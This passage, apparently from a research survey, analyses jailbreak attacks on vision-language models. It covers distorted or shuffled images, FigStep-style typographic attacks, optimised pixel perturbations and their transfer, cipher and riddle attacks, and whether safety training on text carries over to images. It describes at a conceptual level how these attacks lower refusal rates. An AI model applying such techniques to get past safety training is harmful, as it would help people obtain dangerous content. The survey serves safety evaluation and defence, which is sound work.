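Success can peak at mild distortion, as in the following example with invented numbers. With an intact image, I is 0.95, r is 0.80 and q is 0.90, so the success rate is about 17 percent. Mild distortion lowers I to 0.90 and q to 0.85, but it also lowers r to 0.50, and success rises to 38 percent. Strong distortion lowers r further, to 0.20, but I falls to 0.30 and q to 0.50, so success drops to 12 percent. Success rises while the proportional gain from fewer refusals exceeds the combined proportional losses in comprehension and answer quality, and it peaks where the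 two are equal.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, provided that every success requires the model to understand and not refuse. It doesn't assume that understanding and refusal are independent, because r covers only cases the model has understood. It would also hold if distortion destroyed comprehension first, but then there would be no peak. Experiments are needed to show whether refusal weakens first.

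#### Shuffled images on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5

Zhou and colleagues tested comprehension and refusal separately on two closed models, using all of MM-SafetyBench. To test comprehension, they asked each model for key phrases from the image and measured how similar these were to the benchmark's own phrases. They also asked whether the input was harmful, and the correct answer was always yes. To test refusal, they sent the request itself and counted explicit refusals.

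| | Intact | Mildest shuffling | Second level | Third level | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: phrase similarity | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o-mini: called harmful | 38.8% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini: refused | 84.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5: phrase similarity | 0.189 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.219 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5: called harmful | 5.6% | 21.6% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
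| GPT-5: refused | 97.7% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5: average harm score (1 to 5) | 1.45 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

The GPT-4o-mini results fit the explanation well. The mildest shuffling cut refusals by almost 11 percentage points but barely changed either measure of comprehension. Both measures declined clearly only at the stronger levels. GPT-5 refused far more often at every level, but its refusal rate also fell with each increase in shuffling. Its answers were most harmful on average at the mildest level.

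However, some GPT-5 figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5 labeled only 5.6 percent of the intact inputs harmful while refusing 97.7 percent of the requests, and the share it labeled harmful almost quadrupled when the images were in pieces. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding stayed intact or improved. But GPT-5 may have refused to label many of the intact images, in which case the measure partly reflects refusal.

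The harm scores don't fit the refusal rates either. If every refusal at the mildest level had scored 1 and every other answer had scored 5, the average would have been 1.36, well below the reported 2.24. Either the judge gave many refusals more than the minimum score or the two figures come from different sets of answers.

The refusal test also included the harmful question as typed text beside the image, so the models could read the full request without the picture. The drop in refusals therefore shows that an odd image can make models less likely to refuse, but not that harmful content evaded refusal because the image conveyed it.

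#### Distorted lettering

Zhou and colleagues also tested distorted lettering. They varied the appearance of the text in a FigStep-style typographic jailbreak at several strengths and tested it on Qwen2.5-VL with 2,000 harmful requests.

| Distortion | Refused | Succeeded | Sum of the two | Phrase similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.52% | 42.45% | 100.97% | 0.250 |
| Low | 50.86% | 50.20% | 101.06% | 0.255 |
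| Medium | 36.07% | 56.80% | 92.87% | 0.253 |
| High | 17.53% | 12.65% | 30.18% | 0.231 |
| Extreme | 6.10% | 10.80% | 16.90% | 0.227 |

From no distortion to medium distortion, refusals fell by 22 percentage points and successes rose by 14, while the model's ability to recover the request barely changed. At high distortion, refusals halved again, but the success rate dropped from 56.80 to 12.65 percent. At the extreme level, at least 83 percent of the answers were neither refusals nor successes.

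With no distortion and with low distortion, refusals and successes add up to more than 100 percent, so the researchers can't have scored them as exclusive outcomes. Perhaps some answers opened with a refusal and then helped anyway, or the two rates come from different runs. The formula treats refusal and success as exclusive, so it can't use these percentages directly. The sums show an overlap of at least one point, but even a larger overlap would not explain the 44-point fall in success between medium and high distortion, which is visible in the success column alone.

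The attack succeeded on 10.80 percent of the extreme images, but the model refused only about 6 percent of these requests. A tester who used only those images might have thought the model safer than a test with undistorted lettering suggests. Comparing two models at a single distortion strength can also mislead, because one may be near its peak attack success rate while the distortion already keeps the other from giving a useful answer.

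#### Pretraining as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that comprehension holds up better than refusal because it comes from broad pretraining, while refusal comes from narrower safety training. They looked for evidence of this in Qwen2.5-VL's internal vectors, using 100 requests that the model had refused with intact images. After mild shuffling, the vectors at the position associated with harmful intent stayed close to those for the intact input. The vectors at the position associated with refusal became less similar to refusal words, mainly in the middle and late layers.

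A comparison of four versions of LLaVA suggests that distorting an image can help an attacker only if the model would otherwise refuse. Against one version with extra safety training, the attack never succeeded with intact images, but mild shuffling raised the success rate. The standard versions already fulfilled many of the requests, and shuffling mostly made the attack less effective.

These results show that refusal can be more fragile than comprehension, but they don't establish why. Zhou and colleagues call the pretraining account "an evidence-consistent interpretation rather than a demonstrated causal mechanism". Refusal might be more fragile because it depends on finer distinctions, because the model is closer to the boundary between refusing and answering, or because of the model's architecture. In their small fine-tuning experiment, safety training on distorted lettering sharply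 reduced the success of the same attack. This shows that the range of images covered in safety training matters, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

Results on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, provide similar evidence. The standard FigStep attack succeeded for 6.3 percent of the 2,000 requests, and the version with varied lettering succeeded for 41.8 percent. On Qwen3-VL, the rates were much closer, at 49.4 and 54.4 percent. GPT-5's safety training may have covered little beyond the well-known form of the attack, which would make the varied lettering out-of-distribution relative to that training. Only someone with access to the training data could confirm this.

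### Pixel changes optimised against a model

Some attacks change an image in ways that look like random noise but are calculated. The attacker uses a model's internal weights to find which pixel changes make a harmful answer more likely, and repeats this until the model gives one. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes work at Florida International University in which such images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers from BLIP-2, a model from 2023.

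An optimised image exploits the particular weights of the model that the attacker used. It is probably also unlike anything in the training data, but that doesn't fully explain why it works, because random noise of the same strength would be just as unusual and would rarely have the same effect. Attackers can shuffle blocks or use odd lettering without calculating anything from a model's weights. A benchmark should therefore report the two kinds of attack separately, even if both look distorted to a person.

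#### The failure to transfer

Earlier text jailbreaks developed on open language models had worked on closed ones, and altered images that fooled one image classifier often fooled others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same kind of transfer between more than 40 open vision-language models. They optimised each image to work with many different harmful requests, against either one model or eight at once.

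The images always worked on the models used to make them but had almost no effect on any others, even when the two models had the same vision encoder or language model. Partial transfer occurred only between near-identical models. When the target had started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data, the score for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the original model. Further training of a single model gradually removed the effect. Strong transfer required an image optimised against eight models very similar to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were not claiming transferable attacks don't exist.

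This is a serious problem for a benchmark with a fixed set of images. Suppose a tester optimises 100 images against one model and publishes them. A second model may resist all 100, but that would show only that the attack did not transfer. The second model would probably fail against images optimised for it, since every model that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked directly failed. The original model could also pass the test after some more training without becoming any safer. To measure resistance to this kind of attack, testers need to optimise new images against each model, which normally requires its weights.

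#### A possible explanation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation. In the simplest case, a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a list of weights that turns it into an output. A second network has the same internal vector and weights, but both are rotated in the same way, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks' outputs.

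If an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between them. If the rotation is random and δ is the best possible attack on the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its average size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2 percent.

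Gupta and colleagues argue that an image, though an input, acts more like a change to the model's internal representation. It reaches the language model as vectors from the connector, and each connector learns its own arrangement of them. When the researchers compared models just after the connector, no two represented the same images in similar ways. Attacks did transfer between models when they skipped the image and optimised the vectors after the connector. Typed attacks also transferred between some models, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent.

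The argument is limited because real networks differ by more than a rotation. The experiments also covered only models with a separate connector, so the results may not apply to models that learn from text and images within a single system. The argument still suggests why typographic attacks are better suited to a fixed test set. Models that can read will recover the same words from a picture, even if they represent the picture differently.

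#### Later evidence of transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimised image that transfers to other models. The researchers made it with a single open 7-billion-parameter model, restricting the search to sturdier patterns, and used the same image for every request. On five other open models, the average success rate for one set of requests rose from 6.0 percent without the attack to 52.2 percent with it. On three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the average rose from 20.0 to 32.3 percent.

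The image caused only part of the rise, because the attack also changed the typed text. On four of the open models, the new wording alone raised the average from about 6 percent to about 25 percent, and adding the image brought it to 58 percent. The results for the commercial models combine both effects. Judging by the percentages, each of these models was probably tested on only about 50 requests, too few to measure a rise of 10 to 14 points with much precision. Within one model family, the attack generally worked less well on larger versions. More recently, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) concerns highly transferable attacks on frontier models, although attacks of this type include images that make a model misidentify a scene as well as jailbreaks.

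A fixed set of optimised images can reveal a weakness in a model that the images' makers never had access to. But a low score on such a set is poor evidence of safety, because an attacker with the model's weights could optimise a new image against the model.

The image that transferred also contained text-like patterns produced by the search. Cui and colleagues suggest that such patterns transfer because different models all learn to read during training. If they are right, an optimised image may transfer between models partly by exploiting the same ability as a typographic attack, even when a person can't find any words in it.

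## Whether safety training on text carries over to images

Safety training on text carries over to images if a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same request when a picture conveys it. People who doubt that this happens usually argue as follows:

1. Safety training data consist mostly of text.
2. Refusal learned from text weakens when the same content arrives as an image.
3. Scores on typed requests therefore overstate how safe a vision-language model is.

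The make-up of the training data matters here only as an explanation for why refusal might weaken when requests arrive as images. If refusal does weaken, text scores can be misleading whatever the cause, and if it doesn't, a shortage of images in the data does little harm.

Weaker refusal makes scores misleading only if the model can also understand the image. The tests with distorted images showed that refusals and attack success can both fall when a model can no longer make out the request.

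### What safety data contain

*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani et al., 2024) states that most datasets are text but gives no count. The public datasets that combine images and text are small. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024) introduced VLGuard, which it describes as the first public safety dataset for vision-language models. Its training set has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful, and about 3,000 instructions with answers. The images include memes, misleading advertisements, pictures of dangerous objects and photographs that raise privacy concerns. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, while each harmful image comes with a single instruction and an answer that explains what is wrong with the picture.

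*SPA-VL* is much larger, with 93,258 training samples on 31,894 images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched a web collection for pictures related to 53 narrow kinds of harm and had a Google model write three prompts for each picture. Other models answered the prompts, and GPT-4V picked the better of two answers to each, so that a model in training could learn to prefer it. An automatic judge rated about half of the prompts unsafe, along with 11.7 percent of the preferred answers, so some examples probably train models to prefer unsafe answers.

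In both datasets, much of the harm is in the typed text. Every SPA-VL sample includes a typed question or statement, and VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images are typed too. A model could learn to refuse many of these from the words alone, so training on thousands of images can still teach it little about refusing a request that only the image conveys.

Later sets are no bigger. *Think-in-Safety*, which adds written reasoning to the answers, has 4,396 samples. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced a set of about 4,000 samples with several images each, in which a typed instruction creates the risk by linking objects in two pictures. Researchers also still use the older data. For *SafeRI* (2026), Ma, Gu and colleagues took all the training examples for a new safety method from SPA-VL and applied the method mainly to Qwen3.5,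 a recent Alibaba model. Even SPA-VL is less than a six-hundredth the size of the data for the main training stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision.

However, public datasets don't show what data developers use. Alibaba's report on Qwen3-VL describes no refusal training, so it gives no basis for estimating how much of that model's safety data is text. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* could not obtain the training data of Qwen2-VL or InternVL2.5, although anyone can download the models. Outsiders can't inspect the safety data of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic either, so it is an assumption that those data are mostly text.

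The claim is best supported for open research models from 2023 and 2024. Xu, Pang and colleagues explain in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) that developers of models such as LLaVA added image input to an existing language model without further safety training. These models learned most of their refusals from safety training on text.

Adding images to the safety data can also make a model refuse more harmless inputs. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT, an open model that writes out its reasoning, on VLGuard. The average attack success rate fell from 58.1 to 0.5 percent, but the model's refusal rate on harmless inputs with sensitive-looking words or pictures rose from 30.7 to 97.4 percent.

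### Photographs and their captions

Xu and colleagues tested whether those inherited refusals work on photographs. They used 20,531 photographs from two public datasets. About half show alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives or insulting gestures, and the rest show blood or pornography. A vision-language model captioned each one. The researchers gave three models either the photograph or the caption, asked them to describe the harmful content, and had another language model judge whether the answer was toxic.

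On average across the seven kinds of content, LLaVA-1.6 avoided a toxic answer for 33 percent of the captions and 1 percent of the photographs. The figures were 23 percent and less than 1 percent for InstructBLIP, and 75 percent and 5 percent for Qwen-VL-Chat. All three are early open models, and none had safety training on images.

The gap is large, but the test is a poor measure of how models respond to harmful requests. Describing a photograph of a beer or a kitchen knife is harmless, so doing it isn't clearly a failure, and refusing could count as over-refusal. The model also has to work out what matters in a photograph, whereas a caption states it outright. The study is stronger evidence that these models treated photographs and captions differently than that they would help someone do harm.

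Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which next word each layer favours. For every word x, they compared layer j with the layer before it:

D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

Here P_j(x) is the probability of x at layer j. They took refusal to begin at the first layer where a word like "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. Hiding a caption's harmful words from the model around these layers reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers.

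At the same layers, the model's vectors for a photograph and its caption were less similar than CLIP's vectors for the same pair. When the researchers added the caption's average vector to the photograph's vectors, the models refused more often, especially when the vector was added at these layers. This experiment is stronger evidence than a plot of overlapping points because it changed the model's internal state and then measured its behaviour. It doesn't fully isolate the cause, though, since the added vector also brings in information from the caption.

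The researchers then trained a model to keep its vectors for an image close to those for a caption, without giving it examples of refused images. This model avoided toxic answers for 21 percent of the photographs on average, while the language model they built it on avoided them for 34 percent of the captions. So part of the gap came from how developers had connected the image encoder to the language model, and training that connection better narrowed the gap without any image safety data.

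Studies disagree about whether image training weakens a model's refusals of typed requests. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between each vision-language model and its original language model when both received captions. Zong and colleagues found that image training clearly weakened refusals of typed requests. On one set of 200 unsafe questions, the language model Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5 percent, compared with 26.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 built on it. MiniGPT-v2 failed to refuse 19 percent of another set of harmful instructions, although its original language model had refused them all.

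Some of LLaVA's training data was harmful, including 247 samples that an automatic filter caught. Retraining the model without those samples lowered the rate only from 26.5 to 22.5 percent. A developer who relies on the original language model's safety scores may therefore overestimate how safe the finished model is, even for typed requests. A comparison of text and images has to use the finished model for both.

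### Harmful words moved into an image

*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) tested requests instead of descriptions. Its software finds the words that make a typed request harmful, lists them in an image and leaves placeholders in the text, so the model has to combine the image and text to understand the request. The paper applied this method to four sets of harmful requests, about cyberattacks, misuse of code-running tools, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, and used a set of ordinary questions as a control.

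They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, all open models. A search for typical phrases identified refusals, and a language model judged whether each answer was relevant. These two labels gave the scores:

- The model understood the request if it refused or gave a relevant answer.
- The response was unsafe if it was relevant and the model had not refused.

All four models refused less often when the harmful words were in an image. The drop was largest for the medical requests, which the models had often refused when they were typed. The models had refused few of the typed requests for hate speech and for one of the cyberattack sets, so those refusal rates could not fall much further.

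Understanding also fell, even on the ordinary questions, which shows that the models had trouble with the task itself. The definition of understanding may understate this trouble, because a model that refuses without having read the list still counts as having understood. Downer and colleagues expect leading closed models to do better but did not test any.

The changed format could also explain part of the result. The original requests had no placeholders, so the image version differed in structure as well as in the kind of input. Typing out the list and the placeholders would have separated the two effects. In a quarter of the 80 converted requests that people checked, the software had also left some of the harmful concepts in the typed part.

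Newer open models do much better with words in images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models on 472 harmful requests. They combined three kinds of typed query with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful picture and the request written out in an image. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the share of requests that seven of the models refused when the request was typed without an image and in the two conditions that paired a neutral query with a harmful image.

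| Model | Typed request | Request written in an image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, thinking version | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

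On average, the ten models refused 93 percent of typed requests, 88 percent of requests written in images and 65 percent of harmful pictures. Two models refused requests written in images slightly more often than typed ones. The technology company Cisco also found that text in an image can be a weaker attack than plain text. For most of these models, refusal carries over well to requests they can read in an image, but less well to requests they must infer from a picture.

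The lower refusal rates for images somewhat overstate the danger, because an image specifies a request less exactly than a sentence does, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Li and colleagues also chose requests that models consistently refuse as text, so the results provide little evidence about borderline requests.

They then searched each model for "safety neurons", individual internal values that affect whether it refuses. Using typed requests, they found 48 to 130 per model, less than 0.01 percent of the total on average. When they fixed these neurons at the values typical of harmless input, refusals of directly harmful queries fell by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral query fell by 20 points. Since the same neurons affect both, the models refuse harmful text and harmful pictures at least partly through the same mechanism.

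The same search using harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and changing them did not consistently affect responses to new pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of harmful pictures is spread more widely through the model. They examined only the language model, so they can't rule out a more concentrated mechanism in the vision encoder or the connector.

A defence that works on text can carry over to images less well than the model's ordinary refusals do. Yousaf and colleagues gave LLaVA-CoT the same harmful instructions as text and as images, and the attacks succeeded 55.6 percent of the time with text and 70.1 percent with images. When the researchers added an instruction warning the model that the input was harmful and telling it to refuse, the rates fell to 0.0 percent for text and 51.5 percent for images. A test using only text would have made this defence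 look perfect. The comparison is not exact, because LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its usual reasoning mode when it receives no image.

### Text-only training that worked on images

Chakraborty and colleagues trained two LLaVA models on text alone and found that their defence worked against image attacks. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from producing certain outputs. Their method minimises

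L = −0.5 × L_harm + L_refuse + L_normal

L_harm increases as the model assigns harmful answers a lower probability, so the minus sign trains the model to make them less likely. L_refuse trains it to refuse, and L_normal penalises changes to its answers to harmless questions. The researchers adjusted only the language model, leaving the vision encoder and connector unchanged.

The table shows the success rates of two sets of attacks on the models that combine images and text. An attack's success was determined by Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

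| Training | LLaVA-1.5, first set | LLaVA-1.5, second set | LLaVA-1.6, first set | LLaVA-1.6, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 54.9% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Unlearning on typographic images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning on typographic images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning on varied image attacks | 7.9% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

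Unlearning on text cut every attack success rate to below 8 percent. It took about 2.2 hours on one graphics processor, while the methods that used images took 13.7 to 14.8 hours. Collecting the images would take additional time.

The result shows that some text-only training can protect a model against image attacks. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training carries over to images, because the researchers didn't test a model trained simply to refuse typed requests. Unlearning discourages harmful answers whatever the input, so it may carry over more easily than training a model to recognise harmful requests. The typed text in some test inputs may also have revealed the harm, which would make text training look more effective against images than it is.

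Fine-tuning on varied image attacks worked almost as well as unlearning on text, but fine-tuning on one kind of typographic image achieved little. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harm in the training data matters more than whether the data includes images. They tested the retrained models' usefulness on ordinary questions, so the results don't show how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

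These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. In the models that Xu and colleagues tested, the language model had learned to refuse before anyone connected it to an image encoder. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the language model after that connection existed. (Xu and colleagues report that their own method beat textual unlearning, but the label on their comparison, "Unlearn-FigS", belongs to the version trained on typographic images. The text-only version did much better.)

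*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) offers further evidence that models can apply refusal learned from text to images. The researchers used text requests to find a refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal vectors that separates refusing from answering. Strengthening it made models refuse unsafe images more often, without any training on images. But the vectors for harmful and harmless images both pointed towards refusal until the researchers subtracted a component they shared. A model may therefore have a refusal mechanism that works on images but be poor at detecting which images should trigger it.

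### Six models and four pairs of attacks

Azulay and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on commercial models. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, using requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They built four image attacks and text versions to go with them:

- **Cipher.** Symbols stand for the words of the request, and a key in an image explains them. The text version uses made-up words and a typed key.
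- **Object replacement.** A harmless object takes the place of a harmful one in a picture, and the scene suggests what belongs there. In the text version, a harmless word takes the place of a harmful one in a sentence.
- **Text replacement.** A harmless word takes the place of a harmful one on something like a book cover. The comparison uses the same text version as object replacement.
- **Riddle.** The model has to solve analogies to find the missing parts of the request. The analogies are either drawn or typed.

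Three language models judged each answer, sorting it into one of the four classes described earlier, from refusal to compliance. The majority class counted, or the lowest class if there was no majority. All three judges agreed on 84.3 percent of 3,975 answers. Of the 624 disagreements, 35 percent were between misunderstanding and compliance, 31 percent were between refusal and misunderstanding, and only 24 cases were between refusal and compliance. The judges therefore disagreed most often about whether the model had understood, which matters most when an image is hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both judges and among the models tested, although neither could decide a result alone.

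The next table gives the attack success rates when Azulay and colleagues allowed five attempts per request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. The text version comes first in each pair.

| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9% | 8.1 / 4.1% | 8.1 / 12.9% | 39.6 / 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5% | 58.8 / 52.0% | 58.8 / 32.8% | 67.9 / 52.2% |
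| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2% | 16.9 / 11.5% | 16.9 / 14.4% | 24.5 / 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2% | 29.5 / 35.6% | 29.5 / 51.5% | 51.6 / 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4% | 39.0 / 41.1% | 39.0 / 58.1% | 62.3 / 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5% | 19.0 / 45.6% | 19.0 / 48.6% | none / 6.3% |

The image version succeeded more often in 11 of the 23 pairs: four of six for the cipher, three of six for object replacement, four of six for text replacement and none of five for the riddle. Its average success rate was 0.4 percentage points higher across all 23 pairs, and 6 points higher without the riddles.

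The cipher pairs are the most closely matched, because both versions divide the request into words the same way and include the same kind of key. Claude Haiku 4.5 fulfilled 40.9 percent of the requests in the image version and 10.7 percent in the text version, a gap far too large to be chance. The gaps for the other models are much smaller. The percentages fit a set of 159 requests, so GPT-5.2's rise from 5.7 to 8.2 percent is four requests, and the two models that did worse on text differ by one request each.

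The replacement pairs are less closely matched, since a scene and a sentence give different clues about what is missing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen models were more vulnerable to the images, some of them by 20 to 30 points, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to the text, by 26 points for text replacement.

The text riddles had higher attack success rates than the visual ones on all five models with results for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the drawings, which models misunderstood more often. The lower success rates for visual riddles are therefore weak evidence that refusal works better on images. A model with better visual reasoning might solve more of the drawn riddles and fulfil more of the requests.

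The number of attempts also changes the comparison. With one attempt, the image version had the higher rate in 10 of 23 pairs, and in three pairs the version with the higher rate was different than with five attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fulfilled 3.6 percent of the text-replacement requests on the first attempt, compared with 6.1 percent in the text version. With five attempts, the rates were 12.9 percent for the image version and 8.1 percent for the text version. For Qwen3-VL-235B, four more attempts raised the rate for text replacement from 30.6 to 51.5 percent, but the rate for the text version only from 25.3 to 29.5 percent. The riddle scores are the same for one and five attempts because the researchers had already tried every combination of riddles and counted any success.

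None of the four text versions is a plain request. On Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models, the typed cipher alone succeeded for 85 to 89 percent of requests, so their main weakness on this test was to encoded requests, whether typed or in images. Safety tests that use only plain text or plain images could miss this weakness. Including text in unusual forms would make text scores less misleading for these models.

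### The effect of a blank image

The text versions in these comparisons had no image, which complicates the results because the presence of an image alone can affect refusal. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a white rectangle to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. It tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

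They measured how readily each model refuses with a formula from signal detection theory. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the refusal threshold is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower threshold means that the model refuses more of everything. The difference z(H) − z(F) measures separately how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart.

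The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0 percent of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1 percent with it. One version of LLaVA-1.5 became more permissive, refusing 61.8 percent of the harmful requests without the image and 29.3 percent with it. Ordinary photographs had similar effects, while neutral text of the same length mostly did not.

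Two of the settings suggest that safety training can determine whether a blank image makes a model more permissive or stricter. Both use versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 that Zong and colleagues released. The blank image made the version trained without VLGuard more permissive and the version trained with it stricter. VLGuard may have taught the model to associate images with refusal, which would also fit the very high over-refusal that Yousaf and colleagues observed.

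Zhang, Feng and colleagues reject the conclusion of Li and colleagues that refusal depends primarily on the text and not the image, but the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. Li and colleagues chose requests that models almost always refuse, which leaves little room for change. In 13 settings of the blank-image study, models refused more than 90 percent of the harmful requests without an image. Adding the white rectangle changed that rate by less than seven percentage points in 11 of these settings, and the two exceptions were both versions of the model MiMo-VL.

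In a matched comparison, it would therefore help to send the text version both alone and with a blank image. If a model fulfils 10 percent of requests as plain text, 25 percent with a blank image and 30 percent when the image conveys the request, 15 points of the 20-point rise come from the presence of an image. Claude Haiku 4.5's 30-point gap on the cipher could include such an effect, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it does, and the blank-image study covered only open models.

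### How much of the argument holds

Open models from 2023 and 2024 that joined an image encoder to a language model without further safety training learned to refuse mostly from text, and the evidence indicates that they refused much less reliably when the harmful content was in a photograph. FigStep shows that typographic jailbreaks also got past these models, though the wording of the attack contributed to its success.

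Most of the newer open models that Li and colleagues tested refuse clearly harmful requests written in an image nearly as often as typed ones. Harmful pictures remain a problem for several of these models, and the tests of Qwen3-VL show that attacks that use unusual images can succeed where the text version fails.

For closed models, the evidence shows only that refusal sometimes fails to carry over from text to images. One attack succeeded much more often with images than with text against Claude Haiku 4.5, as did two others against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against GPT-5.2, attack success rates were never more than 2.5 points higher for images than for text. Nobody outside these companies knows what data they used, so it is unclear whether a shortage of images in safety training caused the gaps.

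Scores on typed requests can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety with images. The error depends on the model and the kind of image, so no single correction to text scores would work for all models and images.

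## Whether training against one image attack protects against others

A developer can lower the success rate of a published image attack by adding examples of it to a model's safety training. The model may then have learned to refuse harmful requests in images generally, or only to recognise one kind of image. Repeating the same attack can't show which, because the model would refuse in both cases.

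Testers can check whether protection extends to other attacks by using a held-out attack family, which the developer leaves out of safety training and uses only for testing. An attack family is a group of attacks that alter the input in the same way, such as rendered text or shuffled image blocks. Testing new requests in a form used in training is not enough, because a model that has learned to refuse any picture of a typed list will refuse new requests in that form too.

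GPT-5 resisted the original FigStep far better than the version with varied lettering. Zhou and colleagues also sent the same requests in six other forms. On Qwen3-VL, none of the six succeeded more often than the original FigStep, but on GPT-5 four of them did, one with a success rate of 27.4 percent. If GPT-5 was trained against FigStep or something close to it, that would explain why the original ranks lower among the attacks on GPT-5 than on Qwen3-VL.

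### Training on two styles of lettering

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the training, fine-tuning two copies of the same checkpoint (saved state) of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each copy trained on 500 harmful queries rendered as images and paired with refusals. The queries used FigStep's plain lettering for one copy and the varied lettering for the other. Both copies also trained on harmless samples from the VLGuard dataset to limit over-refusal.

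The researchers then tested the original model and both copies on plain lettering, varied lettering and shuffled pictures. Each test had 50 requests that were not in the training data. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on plain lettering | Trained on varied lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lettering | 48% | 2% | 8% |
| Varied lettering | 60% | 26% | 4% |
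| Shuffled pictures | 50% | 32% | 30% |

Training on one style of lettering almost eliminated successful typographic attacks in that style. Training on plain lettering also reduced successful attacks with varied lettering by 57 percent, while training on varied lettering reduced successful attacks with plain lettering by 83 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the varied examples covered a broader range of readable text, which would include text similar to the plain style.

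The two kinds of training removed only 36 and 40 percent of the successful attacks with shuffled pictures. Shuffled pictures are the only held-out family in the experiment, because both lettering styles belong to the rendered-text family. The average harm score of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.03 to 2.18 and 2.10 for shuffled pictures, whereas matched training brought the typographic scores down to 1.06 and 1.24.

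Each test used 50 requests, so one request equals two percentage points. The difference between 2 and 8 percent on plain lettering is three requests and could easily be chance, while the difference between 26 and 4 percent on varied lettering is 11 requests and much harder to attribute to chance. The drop from 50 to about 30 percent on shuffled pictures is close to the limit of what a test this small can detect.

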